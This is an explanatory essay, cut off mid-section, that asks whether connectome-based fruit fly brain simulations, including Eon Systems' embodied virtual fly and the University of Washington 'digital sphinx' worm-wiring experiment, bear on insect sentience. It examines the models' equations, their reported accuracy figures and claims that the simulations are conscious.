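# Whether reproducing fruit fly behavior in simulation bears on insect sentience

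## The question and the terms it needs

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the first animal with eyes and legs whose whole brain neuroscientists have mapped neuron by neuron. Researchers have since built computer models from that map, and in 2026 some of the models controlled simulated bodies that walked, groomed and fed. In March, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, said his company's virtual fly was "conscious in a limited sense", as Robert Hart reported in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) for The Verge. In September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed newer fly simulations and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

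Nobody has an instrument that detects feeling in a living fly, let alone in a program, so the dispute depends on argument, and partly on what people mean by the terms they use.

### Sentience, experience and "conscious"

Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, such as pain or pleasure. A creature has subjective experience, or experience for short, if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like for a dog to smell a fox, and nothing it is like for a thermostat to register 19 degrees. Experience doesn't require reflection, so an animal can be in pain without any concept of pain or of itself.

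Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that any sentient being, meaning one that can feel something good or bad, deserves moral concern, however unintelligent it is. He also thinks intelligence is a poor guide to which machines might feel. A program that copied an insect's brain would score lower than a chatbot on every benchmark, but it might recreate more of the brain activity that matters for feeling.

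Writers use "conscious" less consistently. Andregg explained his remark by saying that the virtual fly can smell, see and taste. Matt Webb, a blogger who felt uneasy about the September simulations, reserves "consciousness" for self-awareness in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) and uses "sentience" for the capacity to feel. In Webb's usage, a creature could be in agony without being conscious. When UC San Diego (2022) announced experiments on attention and working memory in flies, it credited the insects with "conscious awareness-like capabilities", which describes what their brains can do but leaves open whether they experience any of it.

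Even "see" and "taste" have two meanings. A doorbell camera sees a visitor in the sense that light from the visitor changes what the device does, and a simulated fly sees in this sense if simulated light changes its simulated activity. In the other sense, seeing feels like something to the one who sees, and only this sense bears on sentience. Nociception and pain differ in a similar way. Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli together with the reactions to them, and it may occur without felt pain. The wiring diagram includes the neurons in a fly's abdomen that detect damage, but one can't tell from the diagram whether the fly feels pain.

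### The fly and its nervous system

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the volume of a male fly's central nervous system at about 0.054 cubic millimeters. The brain takes up roughly three quarters of that. The rest is the nerve cord, which is comparable to a spinal cord, runs through the body, and drives the legs and wings. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Counts for the cord vary. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), a *Nature* paper that maps a female's brain and cord together, gives about 20,000 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues give about 33,000 for the male.

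Well over half of these cells, about 92,000 in the *Nature* map, are in the optic lobes behind the eyes, and about 39,000 are in the central brain. The central brain includes the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain that track heading and guide choice of action. One part of it consists of neurons physically arranged in a ring, which works as a compass. When the fly turns, the spot of active neurons moves around the ring.

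A narrow neck connects the fly's brain to its nerve cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. Apart from hormones, the descending neurons are the brain's only means of influencing a step. The *Nature* team infers from the wiring that motor neurons are influenced mainly by sense organs in the same part of the body, and that the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these local loops but are not essential for action.

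Fruit flies have a wide range of behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an automated analysis of posture that identified more than 100 behavioral states. Males court by vibrating a wing to produce a species-specific song. Flies fight, remember how past fights went, and copy the mate choices of other flies. Genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and the bias lasts for days. Internal state also affects behavior. Hungry flies often seek out cooler places than sated ones, and isolation makes flies more aggressive and disrupts their sleep. In the San Diego experiments, researchers put flies in a virtual-reality arena and watched a memory trace form in the brain and then fade.

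Flies were the first walking animals to have a complete connectome, or wiring map, mostly because they are small. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that produced the first such map, lists a 302-neuron worm in 1986, a fly larva with 3,000 neurons in 2023 and the adult female fly's brain in 2024. Before the fly, only worms, sea squirts and comb jellies had complete maps, with thousands or tens of thousands of synapses each. An adult fly has on the order of a hundred million. A mouse is far out of reach at that level of detail, since the images of one mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Flies also have advantages besides size. *A connectomics milestone*, by Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google Research, notes that geneticists have relied on flies for generations because they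 live short lives and behave in stereotyped ways. Their brains are stereotyped too, so a map of one fly's brain is a fair guide to another's.

### What a connectome contains and what it omits

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and of the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals and image it in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from layer to layer, and people then correct its mistakes. Those corrections took an estimated 44 person-years for the male fly (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*).

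A modeler takes from all this a large table of numbers, the matrix $A$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons never touch. Modelers usually add a sign to each entry, positive if the sending neuron excites its target and negative if it inhibits it.

Mapping "every synapse" is still an aspiration. Berg and colleagues detected 312 million receiving sites in the male fly but could attach both ends of the connection to corrected neurons for only 40.1 percent of them. That is about 125 million connections, the total Google gave when it announced the map. In the *Nature* map of the female, the corresponding share is 18 percent.

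The larger gaps would remain even in a perfect map. Mineault notes that the matrix counts synapses but doesn't show how much current each one passes, how strong it is, how long it takes to act, or each neuron's own electrical properties. Those properties depend on the cell's internal processes, receptors and ion channels, and electron microscopy shows very little of that chemistry. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* (2025) adds to this list electrical synapses, where current flows directly from cell to cell. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told the magazine that a model without them will miss many parallel pathways.

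Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond, are a harder case. Software can now predict from a synapse's appearance which transmitter a neuron releases, and the *Nature* team used it to label cells that release dopamine, serotonin and six other substances. So the map can show where dopamine comes from, but not how much a neuron releases at a given moment, how far the dopamine spreads, or what effect it has. A hungry fly and a sated one could have the same connectome and still act differently.

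The map also records only one animal at one moment, so it doesn't show how the brain's connections change with experience. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, thinks this change is what makes a brain a brain, and she finds it odd to model a brain without it.

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how much these omissions matter. In 2012 Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the point publicly at Columbia University. Seung argued that a connectome could reveal how the brain computes, while Movshon argued that function could not be worked out so easily from structure. Seung can now cite models that start from the connectome and have made correct predictions about living flies. Movshon can cite Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin, who recorded from neurons in the fly's visual system and found that cells with similar connections did not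 reliably respond in similar ways.

### Simulation, emulation and two kinds of fidelity

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", which people often use as synonyms, following a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when it has the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal process. An emulation produces those outputs because it carries out the same internal causal process as its target, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

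A whole-brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's processes as well as its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, which includes requirements for wiring, cell types, neuromodulation and the capacity of connections to change. An emulation that meets this standard may still be inaccurate, so researchers have to measure its accuracy separately, against the animal. Birch prefers "whole-brain emulation" to Andregg's phrase "uploaded animal" because the rest of the animal isn't uploaded.

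A model can be accurate in two ways. Behavioral fidelity is how closely its movements and choices match the animal's, and biological fidelity is how closely its internal parts and processes match. A model can have a good deal of either without the other. An ordinary neural network trained to copy films of walking flies could produce a lifelike gait without resembling the fly's brain, while a model with every neuron in the right place could still fail to walk. The two goals can also conflict. Benjamin Cowley, who models the fly's visual system at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it becomes to train it to match recorded behavior.

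### Three questions and two directions of inference

The claim that a virtual fly feels something because it copies a fly bundles together three questions.

1. Do living flies feel anything?
2. Does the model reproduce whatever in the fly would make it feel?
3. Would reproducing that in a computer be enough?

The claim needs a yes each time. Write $F$ for "flies feel", $R$ for "the model reproduces what matters" and $C$ for "doing so in a computer is enough". The chance that the model inherits experience from the fly is then

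$$P(F) \times P(R \mid F) \times P(C \mid F, R).$$

Someone who gave each factor an even chance would get a product of one in eight. These numbers are only illustrative, and the product leaves out any chance that the model feels something for reasons unrelated to flies. Still, multiplying the factors shows how two people can agree about flies and disagree completely about the model.

Nobody knows what in a fly's brain would produce feeling, so we can't tell whether the model reproduces it. If feeling comes from the broad pattern of signaling between brain regions, a crude model might already have some of it. But the connectome doesn't include neuromodulators or the chemistry inside cells, so if feeling depends on those, a model built from the connectome alone would leave out what produces it.

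Philosophers disagree more deeply about whether a computer would be enough. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for experience, whatever the hardware. The biological view is that experience depends on properties of living tissue that a digital computer lacks. Gizmodo reported that Eon takes the functionalist side, at least about perfect copies. Functionalists disagree about grain, or how closely the computations must match. Some would accept the same general type of computation, while others would require every step, including those inside each neuron. Birch takes functionalism seriously but does not commit to it. He thinks an animal is more likely to feel than its software copy, but says the copy could still be a sentience candidate, his term for a system with a realistic, evidence-based possibility of being sentient.

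So far the question has been whether a model of a fly would inherit the fly's experience. One can also ask whether a working model should change anyone's mind about real insects. Suppose a biologist takes some behavior, such as tending a wound, as a sign of pain. The behavior is evidence of feeling to the extent that it is more likely in an animal that feels than in one that doesn't. Suppose also that a simple program tends its simulated wound in the same way. If the program feels nothing, the behavior can arise without feeling, and the biologist has some reason to give it less weight in the fly. But this argument assumes that the program feels nothing, and a functionalist who thinks it might feel something has no such reason to discount the behavior.

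## The virtual fly of March 2026 and the claim that it is conscious

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) introduced the brain model used in Eon's virtual fly. It appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, 17 months before the announcement that made the model famous. Philip Shiu, the first author, now works at Eon, whose contribution was to connect the model to a simulated body. Most of the evidence that the model resembles a fly dates from 2024, before the model had a body.

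### The brain model

The model has 127,400 neurons, which was every neuron that people had finished correcting in the map of the female fly's brain. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified neuron that sums its inputs, leaks charge, and fires on reaching a threshold. Two numbers describe the state of neuron $i$. One is the voltage across its membrane, $v_i$. The other, $g_i$, is the drive it is currently getting from its synapses. They change according to

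$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_m}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

The first equation moves the voltage toward a level $g_i$ above rest, or back to rest if there is no drive. The membrane constant $T_m$, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast this happens. The second equation makes the drive fade with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, the drive on neuron $i$ jumps by $w_{ji}$, the weight of the connection, 1.8 milliseconds later. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts (mV) and the threshold is −45 mV. A neuron that reaches the threshold fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. All 127,400 neurons have the same constants, whatever their shape or size.

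What distinguishes one neuron from another is its connections. Each weight is

$$w_{ji} = s_j \times N_{ji} \times W_{\text{syn}},$$

where $N_{ji}$ is the synapse count from $j$ to $i$ in the connectome, and the sign $s_j$, $+1$ or $-1$, follows from neuron $j$'s predicted transmitter. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The others include the roughly 7 percent that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. These are neuromodulators in a living fly, but in the model a dopamine neuron gives its targets a brief push and does nothing else.

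The team fitted only one constant, the strength of a single synapse ($W_{\text{syn}}$), and took the rest from earlier recordings and models. They set $W_{\text{syn}}$ at 0.275 mV because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove a feeding motor neuron at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. For comparison, they mention a different kind of network, trained to perform a task, that has 734 free parameters. Mineault classes the Shiu model among "YOLO sims" because the team skipped nearly all the fitting that other modelers do.

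### A worked example

How much input does it take to make one of these neurons fire? Suppose a neuron is at rest when $n$ excitatory synapses all deliver their input at the same instant. The drive jumps to $0.275n$ mV and starts to fade while the voltage is still rising. Solving the two equations gives the voltage above rest, $u$, after $t$ milliseconds:

$$u(t) = \frac{0.275\,n}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right).$$

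This peaks after about 9.2 milliseconds, at roughly $0.0433n$ mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron fires only if $n$ is at least $7/0.0433 \approx 161.7$, which means 162 synapses.

If the drive didn't fade, 26 synapses would be enough, because $26 \times 0.275 = 7.15$. The fading raises the requirement about sixfold, because most of the drive is gone by the time the slow membrane responds.

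Repeated input is more effective than a single volley. A synapse active at 100 Hz adds 0.275 mV of drive every 10 milliseconds, and each addition lasts about 5 milliseconds, so the synapse supplies about 0.14 mV on average. Around 50 such synapses can hold a neuron at threshold. Many connections in the fly's brain are this strong when all the neurons of a type are counted together, so activity that starts in a few sensory neurons can spread far through the model.

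Without a stimulus, every neuron in the simulated brain stays at −52 mV and none fire, whereas living brains are always active.

### Feeding and grooming without a body

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it drinks through. A motor neuron named MN9 lifts the largest segment. The brain map includes both the taste neurons and MN9, so the model covers the whole route from taste to motor command.

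Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at different rates. Firing at 10 Hz activated 45 other neurons, and firing at 200 Hz activated 455. MN9 was among them, and it fired more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis toward food. To check whether the wiring mattered, the team shuffled the connection weights at random. Sugar input at 100 Hz activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only one run out of 100 with shuffled weights.

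Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger extension of the proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight made MN9 fire when the team activated them directly. The model was less accurate about which types are necessary for feeding. Real flies need five of the ten to start feeding on sugar, but only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent when silenced in the model.

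The largest test covered 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region. For each type, the team bred flies in which red light activates only those cells, then shone the light on ten flies and watched for the proboscis to lift. They also activated the same cell types in the model at 50 Hz.

| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
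| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model made some predictions before anyone knew the answer. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9. When the team used light to activate the Ir94e neurons in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water. The model also predicted that strong sugar would overcome the effect of Ir94e neurons but not that of bitter-sensing neurons, and tests in real flies confirmed this.

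The team ran a second, separate test of the model on the grooming circuit. Flies wipe their antennae with their forelegs when something disturbs touch-sensitive neurons there. The team activated 147 of these neurons in the model, and the activity reached all four types of neuron that earlier experiments had placed in the circuit, including the descending neurons that trigger the wiping. One group of the touch neurons makes 78 synapses onto a key neuron called aBN1. At 100 Hz, by the arithmetic above, those synapses supply nearly 11 mV of drive, more than the 7 mV needed. But aBN1 barely responded in the model, because three inhibitory neurons cancelled the input. The team found that aBN1 also barely responded in living flies, but didn't test whether the same three neurons were the reason.

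Some of the model's wrong predictions have likely explanations. Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses feeding. In the model that second cell is already silent, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, slow-acting signaling molecules that the model leaves out. The team disrupted a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, and the flies behaved much as they did when the team silenced Usnea.

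The results also depend on a guess that glutamate is inhibitory, though it can excite or inhibit in flies. When the team counted it as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. Changing $W_{\text{syn}}$ by 30 percent in either direction affected the results much less.

### How Eon connected the brain to a body

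In Eon's video, a fly walks around a sandpit, follows invisible taste cues toward slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, and then eats. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems explained how the simulation works in a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats a cycle of four steps.

In the first step, the program turns an event in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons. If a leg or the proboscis touches something sweet, the program makes the sugar-sensing neurons fire. Dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, as in the 2024 grooming test. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon acknowledges that exchanging information at this interval may be too slow for some behaviors.

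Next the program reads a few output neurons. Activity in a descending neuron called oDN1 sets forward speed. Two more, DNa01 and DNa02, set the steering, and the antennal descending neurons switch on grooming. The program reads MN9 for feeding. Many of a real fly's descending neurons work in groups, and Eon describes its selection as "quite sparse".

In the last step, separate controllers turn these few signals into movement. They belong to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Its physics engine calculates forces and contact with the ground. Eon slightly modified the walking controllers, which had learned to imitate how real flies walk. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what it touches, and the cycle starts again.

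Eon's engineers set by hand how fast a sensory neuron should fire for a given stimulus, and how much a given firing rate in a descending neuron should change, for example, the speed of a turn. Eon describes these settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".

The brain model sends the controllers something like "forward", "left" or "groom", and the controllers work out how to move the six legs. In a living fly, that is largely the job of the nerve cord, which Eon's model doesn't include. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict where a car goes, but the leg movements that viewers admire come from the controllers, which Eon didn't build from the connectome.

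*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, makes the same point by proposing to replace the whole connectome with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their simulated body steering itself through a task without a connectome.

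### The eyes, and what else is missing

Vision comes from a second brain model, which Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. It covers tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathway. Its wiring follows the connectome, and they trained the remaining parameters on a visual task. The trained model predicted the activity of real neurons well. Eon passes the virtual fly's view of the sandpit through this model and copies the resulting activity into the matching neurons of the Shiu model.

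Eon itself calls the visual model's activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Neurons that detect a looming object do activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, says in its critique *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the glowing neurons beside the fly in the video show the visual model at work. The brain activity that viewers saw therefore hardly affected the fly's behavior.

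The virtual fly also lacks much of what makes one moment different from another for a real fly. It can't learn, because its connections never change. It has no hunger, hormones, neuropeptides or mating state, and dopamine only gives its neurons a quick push. It would respond to its hundredth drop of sugar as it did to its first, apart from random variation and any activity still circulating in the network.

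### Where 91 percent and 95 percent came from

Andregg (2026) wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy". Most readers would take this to mean that someone compared the virtual fly's behavior with a real fly's and found a 91 percent match. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained that Eon's technical post didn't explain the number.

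Andregg cited no source for the figure, but the same number appears in the 2024 *Nature* paper he named as the source of his neuron model. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experimental results, and 91 percent matched. These are predictions of the kind described above, such as that a particular neuron responds to water or makes MN9 fire. None of them involves a simulated body. The count can't include anything the virtual fly did in the sandpit, because the paper came out 17 months earlier.

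The 91 percent accuracy also depends partly on easy cases. Most of the 106 cell types in the screen have no effect on the proboscis, and each correct prediction of no effect counts toward the total. Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84 percent.

The 95 percent figure comes from Alexander Wissner-Gross, Eon's cofounder. In his essay *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* (2026), which a forum user called General_Effort reposted, he wrote that the Shiu model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". He doesn't say which test he means, but it is most likely the screen, where the model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. The figure had a different meaning in Gizmodo, where Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* (2026) reported that, according to Eon, the firing of the virtual neurons matched that of neurons in a real fly's brain with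 95 percent accuracy. The 2024 paper doesn't measure that. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they rely instead on broad differences between conditions.

The 95 percent score on the screen also needs a baseline. Only 14 of the 106 cell types made real flies extend the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would score 87 percent. Better evidence for the model is that it found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, while 11 cell types picked at random would have included one or two. That is a real achievement for a model with one fitted constant, and it shows that the wiring carries a lot of information about which neurons can trigger proboscis extension. The score doesn't measure how a fly behaves over time or how closely the model's activity across the whole brain matches a real fly's.

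### "It can smell, see, taste"

On 8 March, Andregg called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" but added that nobody knows what its experience is. He said Eon took seriously the possibility that it has experiences and was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He soon went further in his remark to The Verge about limited consciousness. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, he said his colleagues shared this view, and the only grounds he gave were that the fly "can smell, see, taste, etc."

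Of the three senses he named, taste has the best support, at least if "taste" means that sweet things change what the fly does. Sugar in the virtual world activates the right receptors, and their activity spreads through thousands of measured connections to MN9. The case for smell is less clear. Eon Systems mentions using NeuroMechFly's simulated sense of smell, but also describes smell as something one "can" implement in the same way as taste, and the cues the fly follows in the video are taste cues. Visual input reaches the brain model but barely affects behavior. The fly's behavior is therefore no evidence that it sees, though this doesn't count against visual experience, since people see many things they never act on.

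Even if all three senses worked perfectly, the virtual fly might still see only as a doorbell camera does, without any experience of seeing. Andregg would also need a reason to think that the fly experiences sweetness when it responds to sugar, since the three-rule program responds to sugar too. Even people have some responses they don't feel, such as their pupils narrowing in bright light.

Andregg could reply that the virtual fly differs from a set of three rules in what happens between the sugar and the response. A functionalist can take that reply seriously. But the argument would then depend on flies having experience and on the model reproducing whatever gives it to them, rather than on the fly's ability to smell, see and taste. Andregg offered no evidence for either claim.

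It is also hard to see what changed in March 2026 that would make the virtual fly conscious. Shiu's brain model already detected sugar in 2024, in the sense that activity in its sugar neurons spread to MN9, and the *Nature* paper does not claim that the model enjoyed the sugar. Eon added a loop in which the fly's own movements affect what it senses next. Many robots and video game characters also have such a loop, so anyone who thinks it turns processing into experience has to explain why it would do so in the fly but not in them.

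"In a limited sense" could mean two things. If Andregg meant that the program detects things and reacts to them, he is right, but then "conscious" means no more than "responsive". If he meant that the fly has a narrow range of real experiences, he made a strong claim without an argument that establishes it. His promise of a rich environment suggests the second reading, since something that only reacts wouldn't need one. The promise also fits oddly with the model, because the environment would have little effect on what this fly does and would leave no lasting memory.

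Some neuroscientists would reject the claim that the virtual fly is conscious even if it were a flawless copy. Karl Friston of University College London told Wright that inferring experience from the simulation of a conscious system is "a category error", and Anil Seth compares the inference to expecting a computer to get wet inside when it simulates a rainstorm. Functionalists disagree, but they don't have to accept that Eon's fly is conscious, because it is far from a flawless copy. Mineault is also firm that nobody has uploaded a fly.

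### The experts' criticisms and Eon's replies

Most of the criticism in March was about the word "uploaded". It also bears on consciousness, because the best reason to suspect that the virtual fly feels anything would be that it closely resembled an animal that does.

Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, and that its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. That is slightly too harsh on the Shiu model, which uses predicted transmitters to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits and uses synapse counts to estimate connection strength. But synapse counts are a crude estimate, and labeling each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory captures little of its chemistry. Eon agrees with Nayebi's main point. In its technical post, it lists ion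 channels, learning, hormones and internal states as missing from the model, and says that the results are not yet proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behavior.

Bates wanted comparisons with real flies on clearly defined measures. He also noted that "the fly does not fly". Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI lab at the University of Montreal, wanted code and enough technical detail for others to reproduce the work. Both requests are ordinary. Eon could have charted the virtual fly's path toward food, or the length of its grooming bouts, alongside a real fly's, but it published no such chart.

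The Carboncopies Foundation wants to see whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a fly, for example whether the ring of compass neurons tracks the fly's heading. It doesn't think comparing behavior is enough, because a simulated body with built-in control of balance and walking will turn a badly timed signal from the brain model into a respectable step, hiding the model's mistakes. The sandpit makes it even easier for the model to look right, since there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Comparing internal activity seems the right test for anyone interested in experience, which presumably depends more on what goes on in the brain than on how well the legs move. The test is also feasible, since an earlier model with similar neurons reproduced the behavior of the compass ring, as Shiu and colleagues point out. Eon hasn't reported whether the ring works in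 the virtual fly.

By the same reasoning, some gaps in the model matter more than others to the claim that it is conscious. The missing nerve cord badly damages the claim to have uploaded a fly, but it does less damage to the claim about consciousness if experience in flies depends on the brain. The model also has no activity at rest, no hunger and little neuromodulation. These gaps could matter much more, because hunger is one of the states in which a fly might feel something, if it feels anything.

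It is also unclear which fly Eon is supposed to have uploaded, because no individual fly ever had the virtual fly's combination of parts. The brain's wiring comes from one animal and the body from a scan of another, while the visual model uses a circuit template that the model's developers assembled from many samples of the connectome. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said Eon had "at best" uploaded some of a fly's mind.

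Andregg told the critics that uploading comes in degrees. He granted that the virtual fly "isn't a perfect replica" and compared it to a minimum viable product, the bare first version a startup releases to test an idea. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the good point that if a model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, then the Shiu model was already one, as is every other model that uses anatomical data. The phrase "conscious in a limited sense" has a similar weakness. Unless someone says what a system must have to be conscious to a small degree, it is hard to name a simulation that doesn't qualify.

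Anders Sandberg, who helped define whole-brain emulation in 2008 and whom Andregg thanks as an adviser, was not dismissive. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports him saying that it would be exciting to see what works and what doesn't. Shiu was more modest than his chief executive. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

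According to the same article in The Transmitter, Eon joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and reward. Eon's own post instead describes controllers that learned by imitation and links that its engineers set by hand, and Wissner-Gross had denied that the fly was a reinforcement learning policy imitating biology. The difference matters because a trained link can produce much of the behavior that viewers credit to the brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might also produce a walking fly, and that without the details of Eon's method nobody can tell whether the connectome does any better. Within weeks, a University of Washington team had made a simulated fly walk with the wiring of a worm, as described in *The digital sphinx*.

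## How much simulated fly behavior comes from the fly's wiring

Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and their colleagues at the University of Washington connected a simulated fly body to the wiring of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They trained the link between the two until the body walked like a fly, to show that a lifelike walk proves little about the wiring behind it. The journal eLife published their paper, *The digital sphinx*, with three peer reviews in August 2026.

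### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The simulated body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles are changing. A fixed random matrix mixes the readings and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons detect in a worm. Activity then spreads through the worm's wiring, where synapse counts set the connection strengths. A second neural network, the decoder, compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and converts these into turning forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs.

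Let $x$ be the sensor readings, $R$ the random matrix, $f_W$ the worm network and $D_\theta$ the decoder with its adjustable settings $\theta$. Leaving out the network's memory of its own earlier activity, the commands to the legs are

$$u = D_\theta\big(f_W(Rx)\big).$$

Deep reinforcement learning rewarded the decoder for moving the leg joints the way recorded flies had moved theirs. This training changed only $\theta$, leaving $R$ and the worm's wiring fixed.

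This works because walking is repetitive. The legs cycle through the same positions, so the readings that enter the worm network also cycle, and so does the network's activity. The worm's motor neurons end up carrying a scrambled encoding of the legs' positions, and the decoder only has to learn which forces should follow each scrambled pattern. The worm network doesn't need a circuit for walking, as long as it responds differently to different leg positions. Engineers call this reservoir computing, in which a fixed network supplies varied activity and only the readout is trained.

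Brunton's team concluded that a model can reproduce an animal's behavior without reproducing its biology, and that nothing can be learned about worms or flies from their own model. They wrote that training the worm's synapses as well would have made the problem worse. They still think a meaningful virtual animal is possible, provided modelers match its inputs and outputs to real sense organs and muscles and test its predictions in living flies.

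They also wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring "equally well". They argued for this but didn't test it. One eLife reviewer asked them to, suggesting a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some other simple system in the worm's place, but the August version contains none of these tests. Their absence doesn't affect the main result, since the fly walked with a worm's wiring, which is already wrong for a fly. But without them, it's unclear whether any wiring would work. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, and a second reviewer suspected that the decoder was exploiting a real biological rhythm.

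The third reviewer doubted that the sphinx is meaningless, because circuits that generate rhythms also drive a fly's legs. The reviewer expected the worm's wiring to do worse at a less rhythmic task, such as navigating by sight. Brunton's team knew from the start that their model was absurd, but the reviewer asked whether they could have determined from the trained model if it was meaningful had they used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

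### Running the wiring without training

Leaving out the training is one way to keep a decoder from learning to compensate for the wrong brain. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in October in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), using the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and keeps every constant from the Shiu model.

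Before adding a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists know from living flies. They wrote down the pass criteria in advance and repeated each test on shuffled wiring, in which every neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but was connected to different neurons. Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar neurons made the feeding neuron MN9 fire, and bitter neurons suppressed it. Neurons that detect looming objects excited the giant fiber, the descending neuron that triggers an escape jump. With shuffled wiring, neither the sugar neurons nor the looming-detecting neurons affected these targets.

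The giant fiber then failed to excite the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly the two share an electrical synapse, which the map leaves out. When the team added a connection by hand, the motor neuron fired.

Two of the seven passes are weaker than they look. Activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side raised motor activity in the legs on that side, which met the criterion. But in the simulated body, that extra activity turns the fly away from the activated side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. The same is true of PFL3, a group of steering neurons in the central complex.

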